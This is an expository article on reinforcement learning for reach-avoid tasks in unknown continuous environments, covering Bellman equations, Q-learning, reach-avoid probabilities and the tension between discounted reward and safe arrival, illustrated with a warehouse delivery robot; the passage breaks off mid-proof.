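# Reaching a goal safely while maximising discounted reward: reinforcement learning in unknown continuous environments

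## Background: how an agent learns in a continuous environment it does not know

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by trying actions and observing the results. The agent may be a robot, a vehicle or a program that runs a power grid. After each action it receives a number, called the reward, that measures how well it is doing at that moment. It usually aims to collect as much reward as possible over a long period. Many tasks also require the agent to reach a goal without ever entering certain places on the way, which has little to do with the total reward. Both aims are harder to achieve when the agent does not know in advance how its environment responds to its actions. A continuous environment adds to the difficulty because the agent will almost never be in exactly the same situation twice.

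The example here is a delivery robot in a warehouse. It must bring a parcel to the loading bay without hitting the shelves or driving into the stairwell, and it earns reward for saving time and battery.

### States, actions and discounted reward

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition kernel, a reward function and a discount factor.

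A state describes everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. For the robot, that means position, heading, speed and battery charge. An action is a motor command. The transition kernel, P(· | s, a), gives the probability distribution of the next state when the agent takes action a in state s. It is a distribution because the same command from the same spot can leave the robot in slightly different places, depending on how the wheels slip. "Markov" refers to the assumption that this distribution depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. The state therefore has to include brake temperature if hot brakes grip less well.

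Chen and colleagues work with a finite list of states. A robot's state is more naturally a vector of n real numbers, as in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024). The chance of landing on any one exact vector is then usually zero. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023), which covers robots that must reach a target without collisions, therefore describes the kernel by a probability density. Integrating the density over a region gives the chance of landing there.

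A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions: it assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. Following a policy from a start state produces a run, which is a sequence of states, actions and rewards. The discounted return of a run is

G = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + γ³ r₃ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards in order and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If every reward is between 0 and 1 and γ is below 1, the sum cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), so even an endless run has a finite return. Chen and colleagues call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon, since it sets the time scale on which future rewards still count. With γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps. A reward loses half its weight about every 69 steps, and one that lies 500 steps ahead keeps less than 0.7 per cent of it. For a robot that issues ten commands a second, 500 steps is 50 seconds. A penalty for a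 crash that far off barely changes the return.

The value function V^π(s) is the expected discounted return of a run that starts in s and follows π. The action-value function Q^π(s, a) is the expected discounted return if the agent starts in s, takes action a, and then follows π. Comparing Q^π across the actions available in a state shows which is best there.

### The Bellman equation, and why repeated updates settle on one answer

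The definition of value involves an infinite sum, but a small rearrangement removes it. Take γ out of every term after the first:

G = r₀ + γ (r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …)

The bracket is the return of the same run counted from the second state. By the Markov assumption its expected value depends only on that second state, s′, and so it equals V^π(s′). Taking expectations gives the Bellman equation:

V^π(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ V^π(s′) ]

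The value of a state is the reward now plus γ times the value of wherever the agent lands next. For the best possible policy the agent takes the best action at each step, and the equation becomes

V⋆(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ E[ V⋆(s′) ] }

Because V⋆ appears on both sides of this equation, we can compute V⋆ iteratively. Value iteration starts with any guess for V⋆, puts it into the right-hand side, takes the result as the new guess, and repeats.

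*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives a small example that can be set in a warehouse aisle. The aisle has three cells, with the loading bay beyond cell 3. The run ends when the agent leaves the aisle at either end, with a reward of 1 for entering the bay and 0 for leaving by the other end. With γ = 0.9, the true values of cells 1, 2 and 3 are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The updates below start from a guess of zero for every cell.

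| Guess | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After update 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| After update 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 |
| After update 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

The largest error is multiplied by 0.9 at each of the first two updates, and then the answer is exact because the aisle is short. In tasks without an end, the estimates converge gradually. For example, if a robot sits on a charger and earns 1 per step forever, its true value at γ = 0.9 is 10. A first guess of 0 becomes 1, then 1.9, then 2.71. A first guess of 20 becomes 19, then 18.1, then 17.29. Both sequences approach 10, and the gap between them shrinks by a tenth at each update.

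Mathematicians call an update with this property a contraction, and the proof is short. If two guesses differ by at most d in any state, averaging over next states cannot produce a difference larger than d, and neither can picking the best action. The update then multiplies by γ, which leaves a difference of at most γd. Two different answers therefore cannot both satisfy the equation, because an update would have to leave both unchanged and also bring them closer together. After k updates, the error is at most γ^k times the initial error. With γ = 0.99, cutting an error of 100 to 1 takes about 460 updates. Chen and colleagues point out that this count depends on the effective horizon and not on the number of states, although each update has to go through all of them.

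All of this depends on γ being less than 1. At γ = 1, the factor no longer discounts later rewards. In the middle cell of Murphy's aisle, moving towards the bay and moving away from it then both have value 1, because the robot can eventually reach the bay either way. At γ = 0, only the last step into the bay has any value.

### Learning without the transition kernel

Value iteration needs the kernel P, which the warehouse robot does not have. Q-learning replaces the expectation in the Bellman equation with single observed transitions. It keeps a table with one entry Q(s, a) for each state and action, and repeats four steps:

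1. In state s, take the action with the highest entry, or now and then a random one.
2. Observe the reward r and the next state s′.
3. Compute the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′.
4. Move Q(s, a) a fraction η of the way towards the target.

Murphy traces this in the aisle with η = 1. The first run to reach the bay sets the entry for "forward" in cell 3 to 1. The second run passes 0.9 back to cell 2, and the third passes 0.81 back to cell 1. Information about a distant reward travels backwards, in this example by one cell per run.

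Q-learning is off-policy, meaning it can learn from data collected by any policy, even a poor exploratory one, because its target uses the value of the best next action rather than the action the agent took next. If the values are stored in a table, they converge to the true optimal values provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and that η falls at a suitable rate. The first condition is a problem near a stairwell, where the agent would have to keep trying actions that could make it fall.

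Step 3 also hides a difficulty. Finding the best of four actions is trivial, but finding the best of a continuum of motor torques is an optimisation problem of its own, and Q-learning poses it at every update. Actor-critic methods get round this by storing the policy explicitly. The actor is a policy with adjustable parameters θ; for continuous actions it is typically a neural network that outputs a bell curve over torques. The critic is an estimate V of that policy's value function. In the version that Murphy sets out, the agent draws an action from the actor, observes r and s′, and computes

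δ = r + γ V(s′) − V(s)

which measures how much better the step went than the critic predicted. The critic's estimate V(s) then moves towards r + γ V(s′). The actor's parameters move so as to make the action more likely if δ was positive and less likely if it was negative. If the robot in cell 1 (value 0.81) skids past cell 2 and lands in cell 3 (value 1), then δ = 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09, and whatever command it had just issued becomes a little more probable. This is a form of hill climbing, so in general it finds a policy that small changes cannot improve, which need not be the best one overall.

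Both methods are model-free, meaning that they do not estimate P. A model-based method first estimates P from data and then plans as if the estimate were correct. Chen and colleagues note that the estimated model can be reused for a new task without new data.

### What "unknown" can mean

An agent that does not know P must learn about it through some kind of access to the environment. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025) define the main kinds in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*.

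With online access, the agent picks a policy, runs it from a start state and records what happens. It can reach a far corner of the warehouse only by driving there. A local simulator also lets the agent return the environment to any state it has already visited and continue from there. With a generative model, the agent can name any state and action, visited or not, and receive a random next state and reward. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis on the same questions, orders the three by strength, showing that a generative model can imitate a local simulator, which can imitate online access.

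In offline learning, the agent receives a stored dataset of transitions that some other policy produced, and it cannot collect more. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), guarantees then depend largely on the quality and quantity of the data. For example, last year's delivery logs may contain a million trips down the main aisle but none within a metre of the stairwell, so no algorithm can learn from them how the robot handles near the stairwell.

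These distinctions matter more when a task has a safety requirement. An agent that learns online can crash in the real environment. Training in a simulator makes crashes harmless, but the agent then learns the simulator's kernel, which may differ from that of the warehouse floor.

Access also limits what an agent can learn in principle. Krishnamurthy and colleagues consider a learner that must find a good policy within a fixed class, in an environment with a very large number of states. They prove that a local simulator does not, in general, let the learner do this in a reasonable number of runs, even if the class contains the best policy. Earlier work had shown that a learner that approximates the value function can succeed with the same simulator if its class of candidate functions contains the true one. So the usefulness of being able to reset the environment depends on whether the agent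 represents a policy or a value function.

### What continuous states change

No table can list all the states of a continuous environment. Dividing each coordinate into intervals gives a finite list again, and *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes* (2026) confirms that ordinary Q-learning still works on the resulting cells and that its update is still a contraction. But six coordinates with 100 intervals each make 10¹² cells, and the robot would have to visit all of them.

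The common alternative to a table is a neural network that estimates Q from a state and an action. Updating the network after one visit also changes its estimates for similar states, so experience near one shelf carries over to the next. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as keeping the Bellman equation as a guide while giving up the exact table.

The convergence proof no longer holds when a network approximates the result of each Bellman update. *Q-Learning with Stable Infinite-Dimensional Linear Function Approximation* (Wang, 2026) shows that on a closed and bounded continuous space, with continuous rewards and dynamics, the exact update still shrinks errors by a factor of γ. But a network can only store the nearest function it can represent, and this fitting step may enlarge differences. If the update multiplies an error by 0.9 and the fit can multiply it by 1.2, the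 two together can multiply it by 1.08, so the error can grow with repeated updates.

This happens even in very simple settings. Murphy reproduces Baird's counterexample, which has seven states, two actions and no reward, so the true value of every state is zero. The linear formula that replaces the table can represent zero exactly. Yet when the data come from a different policy than the one being evaluated, the formula's weights grow without limit.

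A two-state example shows why. State A leads to state B, and B leads back to itself. There is no reward, γ is 0.9, and a single weight w produces both estimates: V(A) = w and V(B) = 2w. Start with w = 1. In A the target is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which is above the current estimate of 1, so the update raises w. In B the target is also 1.8, but the current estimate is 2, so the update lowers w, though only half as strongly. If the data contain A and B equally often, w rises overall. This raises the targets, so w rises further in the next round. An agent that followed this policy would spend nearly all its time in B, so w would fall overall. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds the same self-sustaining loop in a six-state example related to Baird's.

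The failure occurs only when three things are combined: an approximate value function, targets that the agent computes from its own estimates, and off-policy data. Researchers call this combination the "deadly triad". Unfortunately, all three are attractive for a robot with continuous states and a limited number of real runs.

The best-known workaround is to compute the targets from a frozen older copy of the network and refresh that copy only occasionally; Murphy calls this a heuristic. Proofs also exist, but under narrower conditions than those for tables. Wang restores the contraction by restricting the approximation to averaging steps, which cannot enlarge a difference. Wang's earlier paper, *Q-Measure-Learning for Continuous State RL* (2026), proves convergence from one long run, though to the solution of a smoothed Bellman equation that only approximates the original. Both results assume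 that the policy gathering the data keeps covering the whole state space, which for the warehouse robot includes the stairwell.

Discounted return gives a reward less weight the later it arrives. Whether the robot reaches the loading bay without hitting anything on the way depends only on whether certain events happen, not when, so a crash at step 500 is as much a failure as a crash at step 5.

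## Stating the goal, the unsafe region and the reward precisely

To require a robot to reach one place without first entering another, we start by defining two sets of states. The target set T contains the states the robot must reach, for instance every position inside the loading bay at walking pace or slower. The unsafe set U contains the states it must not enter before then, such as any position that overlaps a shelf or the stairwell. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues, 2026) removes any states the two sets share from T, so that reaching the target by crashing does not count as success.

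With continuous states it helps to know how far the robot is from each set, and not only whether it is inside. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, therefore describe each set by a margin function. The function ℓ is negative inside the target set and positive outside it. The function h is positive inside the unsafe set and negative outside it. Distances in metres work well. Suppose the loading bay is a square of side 4 m centred on the point (20, 10), and the stairwell is a square of side 2 m centred on (10, 10). Then

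ℓ(x, y) = max{ |x − 20|, |y − 10| } − 2

h(x, y) = 1 − max{ |x − 10|, |y − 10| }

With several hazards, h is the largest of their margins. The margins need not be distances. For example, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, set h to a constant M in the unsafe set and to −M everywhere else.

Hsu and colleagues combine the two margins into a single score for a whole run:

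score = min over t of max{ ℓ(s_t), max over k ≤ t of h(s_k) }

Each step is assigned the larger of the current ℓ and the highest h so far, and the score of a run is the smallest of these numbers. A negative score means the robot reached the target without entering the unsafe set first. If the robot goes round the stairwell through (6, 10), (10, 14), (15, 12) and (19, 10), the values of ℓ are 12, 8, 3 and −1, and h never rises above −3, so the score is −1. If it drives straight through (6, 10), (10, 10), (15, 10) and (19, 10), the values of ℓ are the same, but h is 1 at the second point. The highest h so far stays at 1 from then on, so the score is 1.

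### Why the reach-avoid set is not an intersection

Suppose for the moment that every action has one certain result. Hsu and colleagues define three sets of starting states:

Safe set = { s : some way of acting keeps s_t outside U for all t ≥ 0 }

Reach set = { s : some way of acting puts s_t in T for some t ≥ 0 }

Reach-avoid set = { s : some way of acting puts s_t in T for some t ≥ 0, with s_k outside U for all k ≤ t }

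Each of the first two requirements is often easy to meet alone. A robot can usually stay safe by standing still, and it can reach more places if it is allowed to drive through anything. Hsu and colleagues give two reasons why we can't find the states that meet both requirements by computing the safe set and the reach set separately and intersecting them.

The intersection of the safe set and the reach set can contain states from which safe arrival is impossible. For example, an unsafe pedestrian walkway might cross the whole width of the warehouse between the robot and the bay. The robot can stay off the walkway forever by parking, so its state is in the safe set. It can also drive across to the bay, so its state is in the reach set. But it can't reach the bay without crossing the walkway.

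The intersection can also leave out states from which safe arrival is possible. Hsu and colleagues mention a self-driving car that must not enter a road junction until cross traffic can see it. The target set is the stretch of road where the car is visible, and the unsafe set is the junction. Suppose the car is 8 m from the junction at 10 m/s, brakes at 5 m/s² and cannot turn off. It needs 10 m to stop, so it will enter the junction whatever it does, and its state is outside the safe set. But if the car becomes visible 6 m before the junction, it reaches the target after 2 m, before it enters the unsafe set. The requirement puts no condition on what happens after that.

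### Success as a probability

When wheels slip and people step into the aisle, the same policy from the same state will succeed on some runs and fail on others. Pan and colleagues, whose motivating example is also a warehouse vehicle on its way to a loading dock, define the reach-avoid event as the set of runs that enter T after finitely many steps with no state in U up to that point. The reach-avoid probability of a policy π from a state s is the chance of that event:

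w^π(s) = Pr( the run from s under π enters T without having entered U )

For a threshold p, the p-reach-avoid set of π consists of the states where w^π(s) ≥ p. The largest p-reach-avoid set, X_p, consists of the states where at least one policy π satisfies w^π(s) ≥ p. Raising p can remove states from X_p but cannot add any.

The method for computing such probabilities goes back to work on safety alone. Abate, Prandini and colleagues (2008), in *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, wanted the chance that a system stays inside a safe region A for N steps; their test case was a heater that has to keep rooms within a temperature range. Let 1_A(s) be 1 if s is in A and 0 if it is not. The product 1_A(s₀) × 1_A(s₁) × … × 1_A(s_N) is 1 if the run never leaves A, and a single exit makes it 0. Its expected value is therefore the chance of staying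 safe. Abate and colleagues compute it backwards from the last step:

V_N(s) = 1_A(s), and V_k(s) = 1_A(s) × E[ V_{k+1}(s′) ]

Summers and Lygeros (2010), in *Verification of discrete time stochastic hybrid systems*, extended the approach to reach-avoid problems. The derivation that Fontanari and colleagues give takes only a few lines. A run from s succeeds in two cases: s is already in T, or s is in neither set and the rest of the run, counted from the next state, succeeds. These cases exclude each other, so their probabilities add up. Once s is known, the first probability is either 0 or 1. This leaves

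w(s) = 1 if s is in T

w(s) = 0 if s is in U

w(s) = E[ w(s′) ] everywhere else

For the highest probability any policy can achieve, the last line becomes the maximum of E[ w(s′) ] over the available actions. The equation resembles the Bellman equation for return, but has no reward or γ.

To include a deadline, let w_n(s) be the chance of success within n steps. w₀ is 1 in the target and 0 elsewhere, and the third line computes w_{n+1} from w_n. For example, two cells of an aisle run beside the stairwell, and the bay is just beyond cell 2. The command "forward" advances the robot one cell with probability 0.8, leaves it in place with probability 0.15 and drops it down the stairs with probability 0.05.

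| Steps allowed | Success from cell 1 | Success from cell 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.640 | 0.920 |
| 3 | 0.832 | 0.938 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.941 |
| No limit | 0.886 | 0.941 |

If the requirement is p = 0.9, cell 2 meets it only if the robot has at least two steps, and cell 1 doesn't meet it no matter how many steps the robot has.

### Why the recursion can have several solutions

Suppose a policy parks the robot on a charger for ever. The charger is in neither set, so the equation there reads w(charger) = w(charger), which any number satisfies. The correct value is 0, because the robot never reaches the bay. A wrong value at the charger also affects the states that lead to it. If a state leads to the bay half the time and to the charger half the time, its success probability is 0.5, but setting w(charger) = 1 makes it 1. A discount factor below 1 would rule this out by making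 the update a contraction, but w would then no longer be the success probability.

Tkachev and Abate (2012), in *Regularization of Bellman equations for infinite-horizon probabilistic properties*, trace the problem to absorbing sets, sets of states that a run cannot leave. They study continuous-state processes with smooth transition probabilities and no actions left to choose. When the region outside T and U is closed and bounded, the equation has exactly one solution if that region contains no absorbing set. If it does contain one, setting w to 0 on that set makes the solution unique again, under a mild condition on the set's boundary.

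To look for such a trap, they start with the whole region, discard every state that has any chance of leaving it in one step, and repeat with what remains. In their example, a process with four locations, the search starts with three and is down to one after two rounds.

The computation can also avoid the problem by starting from w₀. The values w₁, w₂ and so on never decrease, and they approach the true probability from below. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros, 2009) characterises the highest achievable probability as the smallest non-negative solution. An algorithm that starts from arbitrary guesses, as a neural network does, is not guaranteed to approach the true probability. Fontanari and colleagues train a network on this equation and assume that every run eventually enters T or U.

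### Choices that change the problem

When a robot has a deadline, its best action depends on the time remaining as well as its position. With ten steps left it can take the long way round the stairwell, but with three left, perhaps only the route along the edge reaches the goal in time, and the policy with the highest chance of success takes it. Hoshino and Nakahira (2026), in *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis*, add the remaining time to the state so that the policy can depend on it, and end each run once the robot enters the goal or the unsafe region. The reach-avoid probability then becomes an expected sum of ordinary rewards, which standard actor-critic methods can maximise.

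Deadlines also make accuracy easier to guarantee. According to Tkachev and Abate's *A control Lyapunov function approach*, discretisation can compute the probability to any chosen precision under mild conditions if there is a deadline, but the problem needs a more elaborate analysis if there isn't. One reason, given in their *Characterization and computation of infinite-horizon specifications over Markov processes* (2012), is that the error bound for the usual grid methods grows in proportion to the number of steps. A bound of 0.001 per step becomes 0.1 after 100 steps. After 1,000 steps it is 1, which is useless for a probability.

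"Certain" success can mean success against every possible disturbance. Li, Gong and Herbert (2025), in *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability*, treat the disturbance as an opponent who picks the worst case. This approach suits systems with an actual adversary or with disturbances that have a known limit. But Fontanari and colleagues point out that it cannot handle unlimited noise, such as noise that follows a bell curve, because a large enough disturbance is always possible. Even with limited noise, it treats a state that fails once in a million runs the same as one that fails half the time, whereas a probability threshold p can separate them. Ding, Kamgarpour and colleagues, in *A Stochastic Games Framework for Verification and Control*, combine the worst-case and probabilistic views by analysing reach-avoid probabilities as a game.

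The threshold can apply to every start state or to an average over start states. Pan and colleagues require success with probability p from every state in X_p. A requirement on the average is much weaker, because a mean of 0.95 could come from certain success at 95 per cent of the start states and certain failure at the rest.

Averaging can also change which kind of policy is best. *On reachability of Markov chains* (2018) studies how to maximise the chance of success while keeping the chance of entering the unsafe set below a limit. Omidi, Begum and colleagues (2026) study this problem with both probabilities averaged over starting states in *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach—Avoid Problems*. In their example, an agent can wait or try. For one choice of parameters, each try reaches the target with probability 0.09, enters the unsafe set with probability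 0.01 and otherwise changes nothing. An agent that keeps trying therefore ends in the unsafe set with probability 0.1.

A stationary policy uses the same action probabilities every time it visits a state. If it gives "try" any chance at all, it will keep trying until it succeeds or enters the unsafe set, and it enters the unsafe set with probability 0.1. If the limit is 0.09, a stationary policy must therefore wait for ever, and its chance of success is 0. If the agent instead tosses a weighted coin once, at the start, and then keeps trying with probability 0.9 or waits for ever with probability 0.1, it enters the unsafe set with probability 0.09 and succeeds with probability 0.81. Omidi and colleagues prove that the gap in success probability between stationary policies and policies that can do this can be arbitrarily close to 1. An actor network whose only input is the current state is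 a stationary policy, so training cannot close this gap.

Under the definition so far, the run counts as a success once the robot touches the bay, even if it then rolls out of the far side and down the stairs. A stronger requirement is that the robot settle in the target set and remain there. Li and colleagues treat this as a separate "stabilise-avoid" problem and solve it in two steps that build on their reach-avoid method. *Dual-Objective reinforcement learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations* (2025) also trains agents for safe arrival as an objective in its own right. A weaker requirement than remaining in the target is that the robot be there at a set time and avoid the unsafe set until then.

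Requiring an agent to stay safe for ever is often too strict in a random environment. If every step carries a 0.1 per cent risk, the chance of surviving 1,000 steps is 37 per cent, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is zero. Requiring safety only until the agent reaches the target avoids this problem.

### Joining success and reward

The simplest way to combine the two objectives is to drop one of them and maximise success alone:

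maximise w^π(s) over π

This can fail when there is no deadline. Delay carries no penalty, as in the previous section's aisle at γ = 1, so in cell 2 beside the stairwell "wait" looks as good as "forward", yet a robot that always waits never arrives. Chatterjee and colleagues state that an optimal policy must choose actions that preserve the best achievable probability and must also make the probability that is still outstanding shrink to zero as the run goes on. Always waiting meets the first condition but not the second.

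To bring the reward back, we can make success a condition:

maximise V^π(s) over π, subject to w^π(s) ≥ p

Here V^π(s) is the expected discounted return from the previous section. No policy can meet the condition from some states, and the formula does not specify what to do there. Pan and colleagues address this with a policy that minimises expected discounted cost at states in X_p, subject to success with probability p from each of them, and maximises the probability of success everywhere else.

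A third formulation counts cost only until the robot arrives:

minimise E[ c(s₀, a₀) + c(s₁, a₁) + … + c(s_{τ−1}, a_{τ−1}) ] over π, where τ is the first step in T

With a cost of 1 per step, this is the expected arrival time. Chatterjee and colleagues list many names for the problem, including the pursuit problem, the first passage problem and the stochastic shortest path problem.

The unsafe set needs care in this version because a crash that ends the run also stops the penalty for each step. Chatterjee and colleagues consider a bonus b for reaching the target, which turns the objective into b × w^π(s) minus the expected length of the run. If b is 20 and the safe route takes 30 steps, safe delivery scores 20 − 30 = −10, while driving down the stairs after two steps scores −2. The bonus has to exceed 28 for safe delivery to score higher.

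The last formulation limits an expected cumulative cost, which makes the problem a constrained MDP:

maximise V^π(s) over π, subject to E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ] ≤ d

If the cost is 1 for each step in the unsafe set, the limit applies to the discounted time spent there, not the probability of entering. It also does not require the robot to reach the goal, so a robot parked outside the unsafe set satisfies it. Pan and colleagues object that such substitutes generally lose the structure of the original problem and need their limits tuned carefully.

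### When it always pays to arrive later

Maximising reward subject to success looks like the most natural of these formulations, but it may have no solution. Suppose the robot can drive round a loop that pays 1 per step, for instance by scanning shelves. At any time it can leave the loop and enter the bay on the next step. The bay pays nothing and ends the run, nothing in the warehouse is unsafe, and γ is 0.95. The robot must reach the bay with probability 1. If it leaves after n steps in the loop, its return is

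1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95^(n−1) = 20(1 − 0.95^n)

| Steps in the loop | 0 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 0 | 8.03 | 18.46 | 19.88 | 19.999 |

The later the robot leaves, the higher its return. The return approaches 20 but reaches it only if the robot never leaves, which breaks the requirement. So for every policy that meets the requirement, another that also meets it has a higher return, and none of them is optimal.

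A stationary policy has the same problem. If the robot leaves with probability q at each step, it arrives with probability 1 for any q above zero. Its expected return rises from 16.64 at q = 0.01 to 19.61 at q = 0.001, so a learning algorithm that follows the reward will keep lowering q. The success probability stays at 1 until q reaches zero, where it drops to 0, so it can't be used to detect that the policy is close to violating the constraint.

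Lowering p does not help. At p = 0.9, the robot could randomly choose to stay in the loop for ever on one run in ten, but on the other nine it would still earn more reward by leaving later.

Rewards can produce this behaviour by accident. Chatterjee and colleagues describe an undiscounted problem where the reward is 1 in the target, −1 in the unsafe set and 0 elsewhere, and a run stops when it reaches either set. If every run eventually stops, maximising the total reward maximises the chance of reaching the target. Adding 1 to every reward would not change which policy is best if runs had a fixed length. Here, though, it gives every step outside the two sets a reward of 1, so the best policy puts off reaching the target for as long as it can.

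With a deadline, a best policy exists again. If the robot must be in the bay by step 100, it can spend at most 99 steps in the loop. There are then finitely many departure times, and the last is the best, with a return of 19.88. If each attempt to leave succeeds with probability 0.8, and a failed attempt puts the robot back in the loop, it has to start earlier. It leaves within two attempts with probability 0.96 and within three with probability 0.992, so a robot that must arrive with probability at least 0.99 can wait until three steps are left before trying to leave.

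The deadline lowers the best return, more so when it is tight. With a deadline of 20 steps, the best return from the loop with a reliable exit falls to 12.45. The robot also has to track the time, because at step 50 it should stay in the loop and at the end it should leave.

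## When a discounted reward can stand in for a reach-avoid goal

The simplest way to train a robot for a reach-avoid task is to give it a reward of 1 for entering the target set, end the run when it enters either that set or the unsafe set, and maximise discounted return. If the robot then crashes too often, the designer adds a penalty for entering the unsafe set and adjusts its size. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) calls this common practice and notes that designers usually treat the penalty as a heuristic. The discount factor strongly affects which environments this approach works in.

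### Discounting as a chance that the run ends

A run that enters the target at step τ has a return of γ^τ, and any other run has a return of 0. To see what γ^τ means, imagine a random cut-off that ends the run with probability 1 − γ at every step. The run then survives τ steps with probability γ^τ, so

expected return = Pr( the run enters T before it enters U and before the cut-off )

Chatterjee and colleagues interpret a discounted version of their problem in the same way. The cut-off comes after 1/(1 − γ) steps on average. At γ = 0.95 that is 20 steps, and only 21 per cent of runs continue beyond 30 steps.

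Some tasks do have a cut-off of this kind, for instance if a robot's radio link has the same small chance of dropping out at every step. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) points out that a single discount factor may describe the cut-off badly if the chance of a cut-off depends on the state or the action. For example, a battery may drain faster at high speed. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (2017) makes the cut-off part of the task by defining "eventually" as "within a random number of steps", with the same chance of running out at each step, so discounting introduces no error. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) say in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* that such objectives "effectively terminate", which is also why an agent can learn them from finitely many samples.

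A designer who cares about the reach-avoid probability w itself gets an underestimate. If every run ends by step H, then

γ^H × w ≤ expected return ≤ w

as *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proves. For runs of at most 30 steps, the factor γ^H is 0.97 at γ = 0.999, so the return is a good estimate of w. At γ = 0.95 the factor is 0.21, and the return could be anywhere between a fifth of w and all of it.

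An underestimate does no harm if it still ranks policies in the right order, as it does in a deterministic environment. There, from any start state, a policy either reaches the target safely and earns γ^τ, which is above zero, or earns nothing. The policy with the highest return therefore reaches the target safely from every state where that is possible, whatever the value of γ, and discounting only makes it take the quickest safe route. In a random environment, where wheels slip and people step into the aisle, policies also differ in how often they succeed, and discounting can rank a less reliable policy above a more reliable one.

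### Two routes to the bay

Suppose the robot can choose between two routes. The short one runs beside the stairwell. It succeeds with probability 0.90, arriving at step 5, and otherwise the robot falls at step 3. The long one goes round the shelves. It succeeds with probability 0.99, arriving at step 30, and otherwise the robot hits something at step 15. With a reward of 1 at the bay and γ = 0.95, the expected returns are

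short route: 0.90 × 0.95⁵ = 0.696

long route: 0.99 × 0.95³⁰ = 0.212

A well-trained agent will take the route that fails ten times as often. This choice is correct for the discounted objective, because the long route is less likely to succeed under a cut-off that arrives after 20 steps on average.

The two routes score the same when γ²⁵ = 0.90/0.99, which gives γ of about 0.9962. Above that value, the long route scores higher. But the threshold depends on the routes' lengths and success probabilities, which the agent does not know at the start. If the long route took 300 steps instead of 30, the threshold would be about 0.9997. If it still took 30 steps but succeeded with probability 0.901, the threshold would be about 0.99996.

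A failure penalty F is another way to change the order. It subtracts F × 0.10 × γ³ from the score of the short route and F × 0.01 × γ¹⁵ from that of the long one. At γ = 0.95 the scores become

short route: 0.696 − 0.0857 F

long route: 0.212 − 0.0046 F

The long route scores higher than the short one once F exceeds about 6. But the robot can also stand still, which scores 0. When F passes 46, the long route's score falls below 0, so the best policy is to stand still.

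| γ | Short route, no penalty | Long route, no penalty | Penalties that select the long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.295 | 0.001 | none |
| 0.90 | 0.531 | 0.042 | 6.9 to 20.4 |
| 0.95 | 0.696 | 0.212 | 6.0 to 45.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.856 | 0.732 | 1.4 to 85.1 |
| 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.961 | 0 to 97.5 |

At γ = 0.80, no penalty makes the robot take the long route. Arriving at step 30 is worth so little that the long route's value falls below 0 while the short route's value is still higher. As the penalty increases, the robot therefore switches directly from the risky short route to standing still.

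Without discounting, the penalty F would set a minimum acceptable chance of success. A route that succeeds with probability w and otherwise crashes would score w − F(1 − w), which is positive if w is above F/(1 + F). With a penalty of 99, the agent should therefore set off only if its chance of success is above 0.99. Discounting makes this threshold inexact, because the later a crash comes, the more the penalty shrinks. At γ = 0.95, a crash at step 3 subtracts 0.86 F from the score, while one at step 15 subtracts only 0.46 F. A policy can therefore improve its score by crashing later, without crashing less often.

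### No discounted reward works for every environment

The designer in this example could calculate a suitable γ or F because the probabilities were known. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) ask whether a designer who does not know them can choose a reward function and a discount factor that work for any transition probabilities. The choice works if every policy that maximises the discounted return also maximises the probability of reaching the target. They prove that for some sets of states and actions, no choice works. For any reward function and any γ below 1, there are transition probabilities under which a policy with the highest return does not have the highest probability of reaching the target. The same counterexample covers reach-avoid tasks, which are a special case of reaching a target in an environment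 with dead ends because entering the unsafe set ends the run.

The counterexample has only four states. In warehouse terms, the robot starts at a junction where it can take a ramp or queue for a lift. The ramp leads to the bay in one step with probability p₁ and otherwise to a dead end. At each step in the queue, the lift stays shut with probability p₃ and otherwise takes the robot to the bay.

Alur and colleagues argue by contradiction:

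1. Suppose the designer has found a reward and a γ that work for all probabilities.
2. Set p₁ = 1 and p₃ = 1. The ramp always succeeds and the lift never opens, so the ramp must have a higher return than the queue, by some margin ε.
3. Choose a number of steps t so large that all rewards after step t together add less than ε/2 to the return.
4. Lower p₃ very slightly, so that the lift almost certainly stays shut for the first t steps. The return from queuing can then rise by little more than ε/2.
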